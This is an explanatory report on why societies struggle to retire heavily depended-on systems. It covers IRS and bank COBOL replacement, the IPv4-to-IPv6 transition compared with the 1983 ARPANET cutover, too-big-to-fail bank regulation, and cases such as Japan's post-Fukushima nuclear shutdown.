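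In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved all 5.2 million of its customers to a new platform in a single weekend. It had been renting systems from its former parent, Lloyds, and the new platform came from its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell. The data arrived intact, but the platform failed under the load. Up to 1.9 million people lost access to online and mobile banking, some for days, and TSB didn't return to normal until December. The failure cost TSB £330 million that year, and about 80,000 customers left. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority later fined it £48.65 million. An independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May found that performance tests had covered only one of the platform's two data centers.

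Two banks are too few to prove that moving in stages works better, especially since TSB was leaving another company's systems while Commonwealth Bank was replacing its own. But the costs help explain why people who run such systems are cautious. The IRS expected a six-month delay to cost up to $70 million. TSB, a much smaller organization, paid several times that for going ahead before it was ready.

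### What AI translation changes

AI models can now translate COBOL into Java and explain in plain English what an old program does. Since 2023, IBM has sold a tool that translates mainframe COBOL. Morgan Stanley said in 2025 that its own tool had processed nine million lines of old code in about five months and saved its developers 280,000 hours. The tool mainly produced plain-English specifications, from which programmers could write modern versions. The IRS reports a smaller use, in which AI tools helped improve the performance of Java code for the Individual Master File.

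AI tools reduce two of the obstacles, writing new code and recovering forgotten rules, but how much time this saves depends on the rest of the project. Suppose a ten-year replacement takes two years to write the code, three to work out the rules, and five to test and switch over. If AI eliminated the writing time, eight years would remain. If it also halved the time for the other two stages, the project would still take four years.

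The IRS record suggests that writing the first version of the code was not the main bottleneck, but the team did miss its standard for the parallel run because it could not fix defects quickly enough. AI agents that can trace a mismatch, correct the program and repeat the test should help with that. They would still have to wait for the next filing season. They can also find a sixty-year-old quirk that affects people's refunds and estimate how many people it affects, but they cannot decide on their own whether the government should preserve it.

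In March 2025 Wired reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wanted to move the Social Security Administration's systems off COBOL within months. The agency, which pays pensions and disability benefits, has more than 60 million lines of COBOL, and in 2017 it had expected to need about five years to replace its core systems. The IRS had scheduled eight months just to run two versions of one engine side by side, so finishing the whole move within months would have meant cutting testing far below what the IRS considered safe.

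### Dependence, fallback and replacement time

The IRS collects more than $4.9 trillion a year, or about $13.4 billion a day, and pays out more than $640 billion in refunds. These totals cover all its systems and measure the money that passes through them, not the loss if processing stopped, since people would still owe their taxes. If the IRS processed nothing for 30 days and then caught up at once, about $400 billion would arrive an average of 15 days late. At 5% interest, the delay would cost the government about $0.8 billion, or less than $30 million for each day of the stoppage. If 1% of the money never arrived, the loss would rise to about $160 million a day. Neither figure includes the hardship of households waiting for refunds, which would be worst in spring. The dependence level is large but uncertain, and it varies greatly with how many people would still pay.

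Agencies have almost no fallback if the old system disappears. The IRS handles over 271 million submissions a year, far too many for clerks with paper files. During a migration, the old system is an excellent fallback for the new one, which makes the change safer but gives the agency a reason to keep both. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, warns in GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) that agencies need a plan for turning the old system off, or they will end up maintaining two.

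Replacing the two core programs took about nine years, and replacement of the whole file is still unfinished after more than fifteen. Commonwealth Bank's replacement took five years. Both were careful replacements that had to preserve existing services. In an emergency, a government would accept a cruder system, perhaps one that made flat payments and corrected them later, and could have it much sooner. A bank would need even a crude substitute within days, because customers need their money to buy food and pay rent.

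In any one year, keeping an old COBOL system looks cheaper and safer than replacing it. The main expense is building the replacement, and agencies can put that off. The old programs get harder to maintain each year, but they still work, and the IRS reports three filing seasons in a row without an outage caused by its equipment. The yardstick leaves out the expense of building a replacement. By that measure, an orderly retirement is a very small loss, because the old system runs until the new one works and the function is missing for a few hours at most.

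## Why is IPv4 still in use after its addresses ran out?

A bank can replace its COBOL programs on its own, but nobody can replace the internet's addressing system alone, because an address is useful only if other people's machines can read it. Each packet of data on the internet includes the numerical addresses of its sender and its destination. In Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4), each address is 32 binary digits long, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses.

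IPv4 had plenty of addresses for a network of research computers, but by 1990 the internet was doubling in size every year. Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, which distributes addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, recounts this history in *The IPv6 transition* (APNIC, 2024). Engineers stretched the supply by handing out addresses in blocks closer to the size each network needed. They also designed a successor, IPv6, whose 128-bit addresses would be enough for every device to have its own, and published its first complete specification in December 1998. The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in early 2011.

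A machine that has only IPv4 can't communicate directly with one that has only IPv6, so the changeover needs two steps, as Huston explains in *How We Measure* (2025). Every machine and network first has to run both protocols, and only then can they all drop IPv4. The second step could be quick, but the first has already lasted about 30 years. In *What's going on with IPv6?*, Huston writes that nobody in the early 1990s imagined the whole transition would take more than five years.

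### Why everyone waited

The main benefit of IPv6 was to prevent a future shortage of addresses. It was no faster, safer or more versatile than IPv4, so a company that paid for it early got nothing extra before the shortage arrived. Software developers had little reason to support IPv6 until computers included it, computer makers had little reason to include it until internet providers offered it, and providers had little reason to offer it until computers and programs could use it. This is the reluctance to move first that Farrell and Saloner described.

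Operating system makers were the first to adopt IPv6, building it into Windows, Mac OS, Linux and the main phone systems. This left machines with IPv6 scattered across networks that only handled IPv4. Engineers tried to connect them through "tunnels", which wrap an IPv6 packet inside an IPv4 one. One automatic tunneling method failed in 20% to 30% of attempts and another in about 40%. Even successful connections were slower than ordinary IPv4, and these problems hurt IPv6's reputation.

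Smartphones then created the demand for addresses that IPv6's designers had foreseen. But running both protocols on 3G mobile networks was too expensive, so operators connected the first wave of phones with IPv4. IPv6 deployment picked up after 2011, when addresses were running out and 4G networks let operators run both protocols at no additional cost. It rose from 0.5% in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018.

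### How address sharing removed the urgency

By then, providers could also cope by using network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one public address. When a laptop at home requests a web page, the router replaces the laptop's private address with its own public one. It also assigns the connection a port number and records which device is using it. When the reply arrives at that port, the router uses this record to forward it to the laptop. Port numbers have 16 binary digits, so there are 65,536 of them. If each customer of a mobile operator needed 500 at once, one address could serve about 130 customers.

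Websites can share addresses too. A browser now sends the site's name when it opens a secure connection, so one machine with one address can host a very large number of sites. By late 2024, the internet had some 20 billion devices and about 3 billion IPv4 addresses in its routing tables, or almost seven devices per address.

A provider can install NAT by itself and benefit immediately, whereas the value of IPv6 depends on whether other networks and websites adopt it. IPv6 has also made IPv4 easier to keep, because most programs prefer IPv6 when both are available, which leaves more of the shared IPv4 addresses for everyone else. The price of an IPv4 address climbed rapidly in 2021 but fell back to between $30 and $40. In the APNIC article, Huston took the fall as a sign that supply had caught up with demand.

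NAT makes direct connections between devices harder, and programmers have to allow for many different versions of it. Websites can mistake many people sharing one address for a malicious bot and block them or make them prove they are human. But these problems are spread across many people, few of whom could fix them by adopting IPv6 on their own.

### How far has IPv6 spread?

The share of users reaching Google over IPv6 first passed half on March 28, 2026, at 50.10% (Ford, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, 2026). A month later, APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) put the worldwide figure at 42%. IPv6 makes up a much smaller share of the traffic at exchanges, where networks pass data to each other. *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (Bush, 2026) cites about 10% at the Seattle exchange, and *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann,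 2026) gives 8% for Amsterdam.

| Measure | IPv6 share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 50.10% | People who reach Google's services over IPv6 |
| APNIC | 42% | People able to reach a service that has only IPv6 |
| Seattle exchange | About 10% | Traffic between networks |
| Amsterdam exchange | 8% | Traffic between networks |
| Popular websites | 12% | Sites that load completely over IPv6 |

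APNIC tests users through online advertisements and weights each country's result by its number of internet users. Its results for individual countries generally agree with Google's, so the weighting probably explains most of the gap. One reader of the APNIC article argued that Google's figure would be 65% to 75% if it included China, which Google's data barely covers. That seems unlikely, since Huston put China at only 45%. The results vary much more between countries than between the two measures. Ford gives 73% for France and 72% for India, but 10% for Spain and 4% for Egypt.

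The exchange figures measure data rather than people, and they miss much of the most popular material. Large content companies keep copies of their videos inside providers' networks, so a video may cross an exchange once before thousands of people watch it. Many of these companies use IPv6, so the exchange figures probably understate its share of all the data people receive. Bush made the opposite complaint about Google's number, which he thought mostly reflected people watching YouTube. Both measures are accurate for what they count, but neither shows how much would still work without IPv4.

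Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann tried to load the 100,000 most popular websites and succeeded with about 82,000. Of these, 58% had only IPv4. Another 30% had adopted IPv6 but still used some component, often from another company, that was available only over IPv4. The remaining 12% worked completely without IPv4. Since 42% of people have IPv6, if IPv4 suddenly stopped working and every person tried every one of these sites, only about 5% of the attempts would fully succeed. The real loss of use would be smaller, because the biggest services have adopted IPv6 more fully than the average site.

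The same researchers found that adoption depends heavily on who has to do the work. In 2016 Amazon added IPv6 to two of its cloud services. It turned IPv6 on automatically for customers of one, and 71% of the sites there are now ready for it. Customers of the other had to change the web addresses they used, and only 0.4% are ready. Both groups have had IPv6 available for the same ten years, so engineering time alone can't explain the difference.

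### Will the transition finish in 2045?

In 2024 Huston extended a straight line through APNIC's measurements of IPv6 adoption since January 2020, and it reached 100% of users in late 2045. He stressed that the date rested only on the assumption that whatever had driven recent adoption would continue unchanged. One reason to doubt that assumption is that the American share in his data had hardly moved since mid-2019. More recently, both APNIC's and Google's figures have been rising by roughly ten percentage points every three years. At that pace, Google's would reach 100% in 2041 and APNIC's in 2043, but the same doubts apply. Even if every user had IPv6, many websites could still have only IPv4.

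Huston was more interested in whether finishing the transition to IPv6 still mattered than in when it would happen. IPv6 was supposed to give every device its own address again, but he asked why that should be restored if the internet can work for 30 years without it. People now find services by name and usually receive them from a nearby copy, so neither they nor the content companies will pay a network extra for IPv6. Huston expects IPv4 to last for many decades and suggests that some countries may already have gone as far with IPv6 as they need to.

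APNIC's 2026 article argued that IPv6 had not failed just because it took so long to reach half, and called uneven progress "entirely expected". Older providers had spent heavily on IPv4 and wanted a return on that money. Newer ones, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, often found it cheaper to build on IPv6 from the start. The article added that IPv4 appears to work well only because engineers maintain layers of address sharing underneath it.

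This explains well why the delay was rational, but the planners who allowed five years clearly did not expect the delay. Huston and his organization agree on most of the economics. They differ mainly on whether running both protocols for a long time counts as success, and neither gives a reason to think IPv4 will soon disappear.

### The switch of January 1, 1983

The internet's precursor changed protocols much faster. The ARPANET, a US Defense Department network, linked research computers, known as hosts. Its protocol, NCP, could not connect it properly to newer radio and satellite networks. Postel's *NCP/TCP transition plan* (November 1981) set January 1, 1983, as the date for a complete change to TCP/IP, the family of protocols that includes IPv4. Each organization had to start converting its hosts by January 1982. In the meantime, relay machines running both protocols would pass mail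 and files between converted and unconverted hosts.

The network was tiny by today's standards. Postel guessed that it would grow from 200 hosts to 250 during 1982, and the National Academies' *Status of DOD and ISO Protocol Implementations and Specifications* later put the number at over 200. A single operator, the Defense Communications Agency, ran the network and could make its switching equipment refuse the old protocol.

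The agency rehearsed the cutover by blocking NCP for four hours in October 1982 and for longer periods in November and December, according to BTW Media's *The flag day that changed authority governance after TCP/IP cutover*. Sites that thought they were ready could discover what still depended on the old protocol, while those that had not converted lost their connection for the day.

When the deadline came, the agency allowed exceptions for sites that justified their request and supplied a conversion schedule. The list published in mid-January had 44 entries, equal to about a fifth of the roughly 200 ARPANET addresses then in the official directory, though a few entries were test ports or other equipment. Nearly all had an end date, from January 16 to May 1, and 25 expired on February 1. In a mailing-list message titled *Question* (Malis, 2020), the engineer who wrote the blocking software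 recalled spending New Year's Day cutting off unapproved hosts and taking calls from their unhappy managers.

The switch to TCP was less sudden than its reputation suggests. For *Who talks TCP?*, Smallberg (1983) tried on January 11 and 12 to log in over TCP to all 323 addresses in the directory, including some on other networks. He reached 171, or 53%. Another 64 were dead, which could simply mean that the machine was off. By late February, he could reach 190 of 325. The TCP Digest (1983), a newsletter about the new protocol, missed several weeks because the laboratory that sent it could not get its mail working.

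A few sites were down for as long as three months, according to Living Internet. Alex McKenzie, who wrote a history of the network, dated the end of the conversion to June 1983, about five months after the deadline and 19 months after the plan. A few users apparently kept using NCP even longer, according to a 1985 report cited by BTW Media.

Nobody can set a binding date for retiring IPv4 or use software to block it, as the ARPANET's operators did with their old protocol. A government can set a date for its own roads, as Sweden did when it began driving on the right in 1967, but nobody operates the whole internet. The internet also has nearly a hundred million times as many devices as the ARPANET had hosts.

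### Why half is not enough

Huston suggested that the transition should count as complete when a provider can run a viable service without IPv4. That requires every service its customers can't do without to support IPv6, which is a much harder test than majority use. If a customer relies on 50 services, and each independently has a 99% chance of supporting IPv6, the chance that all 50 do is only about 60%.

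| Services that support IPv6 | Chance that all 50 work without IPv4 |
|---|---|
| 50% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Many real services share the same cloud company, so they are not independent and the true chances are probably better. But the pattern still explains why passing 50% on Google's graph did not change IPv4's position. A provider can use IPv6 throughout its own network and translate when customers visit older sites. The translating equipment still needs IPv4 addresses, so this reduces the use of IPv4 without ending it.

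In 1983, the agency that ran the ARPANET shut off NCP for most hosts when only 53% of the listed addresses answered over TCP. That is close to the share of Google's users who connected over IPv6 in 2026, though the two percentages measure different things. The more important difference is that the agency knew which sites still needed NCP, so it could give the important ones more time and accept that a few others would lose service for a while. Nobody has a list of the sites that still need IPv4, or the authority to act on one.

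Removing an old system can be expensive even when few people still use it, if those users account for much of its value. Suppose a function is worth $100 million a day, and 99% of its users move to a successor within five years while the rest need another 20. If the remaining 1% of users account for 1% of the value, removing the old system after five years costs $7.3 billion. If they include hospitals and payment networks that account for 20% of the value, it costs $146 billion.

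## When does a bank become too big to fail?

A bank is too big to fail if a government will rescue it because its closure would do too much damage to everyone else. People now also use the phrase for other companies, including AI developers. The banking case differs from COBOL and IPv4 in two ways. Closing one bank calls for supplier substitution, because other banks remain open and can in principle take over its customers. The decision is also urgent, because a government may have only until Monday morning to decide what to do about a bank that is losing its deposits, whereas an agency can put off replacing an old computer system for another year.

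### How one failure spreads

Suppose a large bank closes without preparation. Its customers can't use the money in their accounts to pay rent or employees. Companies that relied on it for credit have to seek loans from lenders that know nothing about them. Other banks that lent it money may not get all of it back. According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the international rules for large banks, trouble at one institution can make trouble at others much more likely because of the contracts between them.

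Panic can do more damage than the direct losses. A bank that owes depositors €100 billion and owns €15 billion in cash and €95 billion in loans is solvent, with €10 billion to spare. But if it has to sell the loans in a hurry at 80% of their value, it will have only €91 billion, and the last depositors to arrive will lose €9 billion. Each depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw early, and when one bank fails, customers of similar banks have a reason to withdraw too.

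Panic undermines the fallback for a failed bank, which is the rest of the banking system. Suppose a bank's services are worth €100 million a day, rivals can immediately cover 90% of them, and the rest takes ten days to replace. Measured by the value of lost services, closing the bank costs €10 million a day for ten days, or €100 million. If panic cuts the rivals' coverage to 40% and stretches the replacement time to 60 days, the cost rises to €60 million a day for 60 days, or €3.6 billion.

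### Continental Illinois, Lehman Brothers and Credit Suisse

In May 1984, rumors of insolvency started a run on Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, with about $40 billion in assets. The bank lost around 30% of its deposits in ten days. The authorities provided $2 billion in capital, arranged more than $5 billion in credit from other banks, and guaranteed all Continental's depositors and creditors. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, ended up owning 80% of the bank. The rescue cost the FDIC $1.1 billion.

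Officials had worried about some 2,300 smaller banks with money in Continental, 179 of which had more than half their capital there. A congressional staff study later estimated that even if Continental's creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, 27 of those banks would have become insolvent. The final losses suggest that creditors would have lost much less. But the study counted only direct losses, so it can't show that the rescue was unnecessary.

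Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with $639 billion in assets, filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, after a weekend search for a buyer failed. The US Federal Reserve said it could not legally save Lehman because the bank lacked enough collateral for a loan. The economist Laurence Ball later disputed this and argued that political pressure had influenced the decision not to rescue the firm.

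The day after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, a money-market fund that investors treated as nearly as safe as cash announced that it could not repay them in full, even though Lehman's debt made up only a little over 1% of its holdings. Investors withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds within a week, and the government had to guarantee such funds by that Friday. The insurer AIG also needed an $85 billion loan from the Federal Reserve. Lehman didn't cause the whole crisis, since AIG had large losses of its own and the financial system was already weak. But the panic spread much further than anyone could have predicted from a list of Lehman's creditors.

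Credit Suisse had assets of CHF 531 billion at the end of 2022. After years of scandals and losses, customers withdrew CHF 138 billion in deposits in the last quarter of that year. The run resumed in March 2023, and on March 19 its rival UBS agreed to buy the bank for CHF 3 billion. The Swiss authorities offered up to CHF 200 billion in additional emergency loans, half of them with a government guarantee, and promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses. That August, UBS gave up the state guarantees, which had cost taxpayers nothing. Unlike in 1984 and 2008, the authorities had a detailed plan for dealing with the bank's failure, but they chose the sale instead.

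### Turning importance into a score

After 2008, governments wanted to know in advance which banks could cause this much trouble. In November 2011, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, introduced a set of policies for such banks, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, designed the score used to compile the list. The committee chose to measure how much damage a bank's failure could do to the global economy, not how likely the bank is to fail.

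The score has five equally weighted categories:

- size
- cross-border activity
- interconnectedness, meaning financial ties to other institutions
- substitutability, meaning how hard it would be to replace services such as payments and the safekeeping of investments
- complexity, which includes derivatives and assets that are hard to value

For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks and multiply by 10,000, so a bank with 1% of the total gets 100 points. They average the indicators within each category, giving some indicators in the substitutability category less weight, and then average the five category scores.

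An invented bank with total exposures (roughly, its assets and commitments) of €1.5 trillion would get 134 points for size, because the banks in the sample had a total of €112.3 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. The bank's other shares here are also invented.

| Category | Share of sample | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.34% | 134 |
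| Cross-border activity | 1.00% | 100 |
| Interconnectedness | 1.20% | 120 |
| Substitutability | 8.00% | 500 (capped; otherwise 800) |
| Complexity | 0.60% | 60 |
| **Overall score** | | **183** |

The cutoff is 130, so this bank is on the list. Its score puts it in the lowest of five buckets, where it needs extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. The top bucket requires 3.5%. If the bank were the same size but had only a 1% share of payments and the other services in the substitutability category, it would score 103 and would not need the extra capital.

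The Committee capped substitutability at 500 points because the category was raising the scores of banks that dominate payments and similar services more than the Committee had intended. Without the cap, the invented bank would score 243 and need 1.5% in extra capital. The cap may be sensible for setting capital requirements, but it reduces the influence of the part of the score that comes closest to measuring replacement time.

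The score also measures each bank relative to its peers. A bank with 1.3% of the sample's total exposures earned 130 points for size at the end of both 2013 and 2024. That share amounted to about €860 billion in 2013 and about €1.46 trillion in 2024. The cutoff has not changed since the end of 2012. A society could come to depend much more heavily on its large banks as a group without any bank's score rising.

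The latest list came out on November 25, 2026 (Yicai Global, *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets*, 2026). It has 29 banks, with JPMorgan Chase alone in the fourth bucket and none in the fifth (the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布*, 2026). BNP Paribas's extra capital requirement will rise to 2%, and the Japanese bank MUFG's will fall to 1% (Walker, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*, 2026).

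### A bank far below the cutoff

Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Measured against that year's sample, it would have scored about 19 points for size, and it did too little business abroad or in derivatives to make up for that low score. Its assets were also below $250 billion, the level above which American law automatically applied many of the toughest rules.

On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds. Customers, many of them technology startups with deposits far above the insured limit of $250,000, withdrew $42 billion the next day. They were trying to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank on March 10. Together, these withdrawals would have taken about four-fifths of the bank's deposits in two days.

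That Friday, the FDIC said that depositors with more than the insured limit would get part of their money the following week and might have to wait for the rest. By Sunday, the authorities had decided to protect every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which they closed that day. They used a legal exception for systemic risk, which requires the Treasury secretary's approval and two-thirds votes at both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve.

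Officials protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors on Sunday because they had seen withdrawals spread to other banks, even though the bank was no bigger than it had been on Friday. The bank still failed, and its shareholders lost their money. The FDIC later charged other banks about $16 billion for protecting uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank.

The Basel rules allow supervisors to add a bank below the cutoff to the list, but only in exceptional cases. To do so, they would have had to foresee that a medium-sized bank with unusually nervous customers could set off a wider run.

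### How quickly could another bank take over?

Officials need to know which parts of a failing bank to keep running, which a single score can't show. The FSB has published guidance on "critical functions", the services whose sudden loss would harm the economy or financial markets. Its test has three steps, which also appear in *DS-2.1.18*, a rule in the Bahraini central bank's rulebook. Officials consider what would happen if the function stopped, how quickly other providers could replace it, and whether the failing bank provides enough of it to matter.

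The European Union uses a similar test. A function is critical if a bank provides it to outsiders and its sudden disruption would probably harm them seriously, spread trouble to other institutions or undermine confidence. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks in the euro area, has banks estimate how long the market would need to absorb each function in a crisis. The SRB's *Guidance on the Critical Functions Report*, in its 2019 edition, gives these bands:

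| Function | Quickest | Fairly quick | Fairly slow | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits, lending and capital markets | Under 1 week | 1 week to 1 month | 1 to 6 months | Over 6 months |
| Payments, cash, settlement, clearing and custody | Up to 1 day | Over 1 day, up to 2 | Over 2 days, up to 1 week | Over 1 week |
| Wholesale funding | Up to 1 day | Over 1 day, up to 1 week | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |

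A replacement time of ten days is fairly quick for a mortgage lender but falls in the slowest band for a payment service. The bands therefore reflect how long an interruption is tolerable as well as how long replacement takes. They do not by themselves determine whether a function is critical. In *QA2019-12*, the SRB told banks that it has no thresholds for criticality and that they should weigh the impact of losing a function against how easily others could provide it.

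According to the SRB's *QA2019-1*, the estimate must cover the time it would take all of a failing bank's clients either to find another provider themselves or to get similar services from an institution that takes over the business, whichever is quicker. Suppose a bank has two million payment customers and ten rivals can each open 10,000 accounts a day. Moving everyone would take 20 working days, well within the slowest band. Selling the whole business over a weekend would be much faster, but it requires a willing buyer.

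Banks base these answers largely on their own judgment. Under a newer EU rule, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2303* (2025), banks still estimate the expected substitution time, but they also report their onboarding capacity, which is how many applications from new customers they could handle in one working day and in seven. This should make the estimates easier to check. But onboarding capacity doesn't show whether rivals would want those customers during a panic, when the rivals might be short of capital or facing runs themselves.

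### Making failure survivable

Regulators have also tried to raise the threshold for rescue by making it less harmful to let a bank fail. A "living will", or resolution plan, explains how the authorities could sell, restructure or wind down a bank while keeping its critical functions running. It covers, for example, which subsidiaries could be sold and how staff and computer systems would keep working. (Regulators also expect banks to plan exits from important technology suppliers.) The US Congress made such plans compulsory for large banks in 2010. In 2016, American regulators rejected the plans of five big banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, as not credible and sent them back for revision.

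Plans of this kind need someone other than taxpayers to cover the losses. Banks on the FSB's list must therefore have a minimum amount of "total loss-absorbing capacity", alongside higher capital buffers and rules on how easily they could be wound down (ABA Banking Journal, *Financial Stability Board releases 2025 G-SIB list*, 2025). Much of this capacity is bonds that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares if the bank fails, a process called a bail-in. The international minimum is 18% of risk-weighted assets.

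Here is a simplified bail-in at an invented bank that loses €70 billion:

| € billion | Before the loss | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 930 | 930 |
| Deposits and other debts | 870 | 870 | 870 |
| Loss-absorbing bonds | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Shareholders' capital | 50 | −20 | 60 |

The old shareholders lose everything. The bondholders lose €20 billion and become the owners of a bank with €60 billion in capital. If all goes well, its branches open on Monday and most customers notice no difference. In the yardstick's terms, the company has failed, but almost none of its function needs replacing.

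A bail-in restores capital without producing cash. The €930 billion in assets may consist mostly of mortgages and business loans, so the bank could still run out of money if depositors kept withdrawing theirs. It needs a lender until withdrawals slow.

### Have the reforms worked?

The FSB's own evaluation, published in 2021, found that the biggest banks had roughly doubled their capital ratios since 2011 and had become easier to wind down. Resolution has also worked in practice for a sizable bank. In June 2017, the SRB took control of Spain's Banco Popular, which had almost €150 billion in assets. It wiped out the shareholders and some of the bondholders, and was lucky to have a strong buyer ready in Santander, which bought the bank overnight for one euro. Branches opened as usual the next morning, without any public money.

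At the end of 2022, Credit Suisse's main capital ratio was 14.1%, comfortably above the requirement, and it had more than CHF 50 billion in bonds that the authorities could have bailed in. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had prepared a resolution as an alternative to selling the bank to UBS. But the government feared that a resolution would set off an international crisis, since no country had ever tried one on a bank of this kind.

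An FSB review in October 2023 was more optimistic, concluding that the resolution framework was sound and that resolving Credit Suisse had been feasible. But it also identified legal difficulties with bailing in bonds across borders and the need for a reliable public source of liquidity. Nobody tried the plan, so neither view has been tested. The objections to using it had some rational basis, because Credit Suisse was losing customers' trust more than capital, and a bail-in might not have brought those customers back.

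In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry put the main responsibility on Credit Suisse's management and credited the authorities with preventing a global financial crisis in March 2023. But it criticized FINMA for granting the bank generous relief from capital rules in 2017, and the government for being slow to introduce a permanent system of state-guaranteed liquidity. Without that system, the authorities had to introduce state-guaranteed liquidity by emergency decree during the crisis.

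Shareholders received CHF 3 billion from UBS in the sale, but FINMA had ordered Credit Suisse to write off about CHF 16 billion of its riskiest bonds. This reversed the usual order, in which shareholders lose everything first. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the write-off was unlawful, and FINMA and UBS appealed. Doubts about who bears the losses could make investors more likely to flee the next time a bank gets into trouble.

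In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed requiring UBS to back its foreign subsidiaries entirely with its own capital, for which it could need up to $26 billion more. The parent bank would then be less likely to run short of capital at home if it had to sell a subsidiary at a loss. UBS called the proposal excessive. The government also wanted banks to prepare more collateral in advance so they could borrow quickly from the central bank.

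In November 2025, American regulators loosened a rule that requires the largest banks to have a minimum amount of capital regardless of how risky their assets are. Since April 2026, a bank's buffer under this rule has been half its Basel surcharge instead of a flat 2%. JPMorgan Chase, for example, has a surcharge of 2.5%, so its buffer is 1.25%. The regulators argued that the old rule discouraged banks from holding safe government bonds. The change also reduced requirements for loss-absorbing debt, so less of that debt may be available in a bail-in.

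### Hours to decide

Advance notice usually makes it cheaper to withdraw a technology, but it can make closing a bank more expensive. If a government announced that it would close a bank in 60 days, depositors would pull their money out immediately. Officials therefore have to prepare in secret and act outside business hours, usually over a weekend.

The run on Silicon Valley Bank was also faster than the quickest band for replacing deposits, which is under a week. A bank can collapse before its customers have time to move in an orderly way, even though they may have plenty of alternatives. In that case, its market share and the number of its rivals matter less than whether the authorities can supply enough cash over a weekend and convince customers to leave their money in the bank.

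The threshold also depends on how much risk officials are willing to take. A rescue has a visible cost, but officials can be fairly confident that it will stop the panic. Letting the bank fail might be cheaper, but officials who misjudge the consequences could be responsible for another Lehman, so they tend to choose the rescue. Creditors then have less reason to worry about the bank's risks, and the plan for letting it fail is still untested when the next official needs it.

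A rescue can also remove the option of a similar rescue later. In 2023 Switzerland had a second large bank, UBS, that could buy Credit Suisse over a weekend. UBS now has a balance sheet much larger than the country's annual economic output, and no other Swiss bank is big enough to buy it.

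## Which technologies were withdrawn despite heavy dependence?

In the five cases below, people gave up something they relied on heavily, so we can compare the results with what they had feared. We can't make that comparison when a government rescues a bank or an agency keeps its old computer system, because the withdrawal never happened.

Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors, and the world stopped making CFCs for nearly all uses because they damage the ozone layer. Both were class withdrawals. Germany replaced Russian gas mainly with gas from elsewhere, and phone companies are replacing Huawei's equipment with other makers' products. These are supplier substitutions. Sweden kept its roads and nearly all its cars when it began driving on the right, which was a coordinated switch, in which everyone changes a shared convention at once.

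| Case | At stake | What took over | Time taken | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's reactors | About 30% of electricity | Fossil-fuel plants and lower demand | 14 months | Electricity customers and utilities |
| Russian gas in Germany | 55% of gas | Other suppliers and lower demand | 11 weeks from first cut to zero | Households, firms and taxpayers |
| CFCs | Most refrigeration and air conditioning | Other chemicals | 8 years in rich countries, 22 in poorer ones | Industry, consumers and rich countries' governments |
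| Huawei equipment | Roughly a third of British mobile radio equipment, and many small US networks | Other makers' equipment | Unfinished after six years | Operators in Britain, the government in the US |
| Driving on the left in Sweden | All road traffic | The same roads, with new signs | 4 years of preparation and one night | Vehicle owners |

### Japan without nuclear power

Japan had 54 reactors when an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and as each one stopped, the authorities did not allow it to restart. The last went offline in May 2012, although the government had never ordered a general shutdown. Two reactors ran again from mid-2012 to September 2013, and then Japan had no nuclear power until August 2015.

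Japan's power companies replaced the lost nuclear output with power from gas, oil and coal plants, many of which had been running well below capacity. Imports of liquefied natural gas (LNG) rose by about a quarter between 2010 and 2012. People also used less electricity. In the summer of 2011, large customers in and around Tokyo and in the northeast had to cut their peak use by 15%, and some factories moved shifts to the weekend. Tokyo had rolling blackouts in the weeks after the earthquake, which had also damaged fossil-fuel plants, but the country had no widespread power cuts in the following years.

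The government estimated that the extra fuel cost ¥3.6 trillion in fiscal year 2013, or about ¥10 billion (roughly $100 million) a day. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown of nuclear after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident itself* (2019).

That headline comes from *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), which found that people used less energy as prices rose, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result. The three economists estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident. Their 2020 research brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, gives about 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. If the effect they measured applied to the whole country, higher prices would probably have killed more people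 within four years than the evacuation and radiation combined.

The finding that expensive heating kills people is plausible, but comparing those deaths with the accident doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake. Closing the other reactors was meant to prevent another accident, so the heating deaths should be compared with the deaths a future accident might have caused, multiplied by its probability. The summary of a later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, keeps the cold-weather result but leaves out the comparison with the accident.

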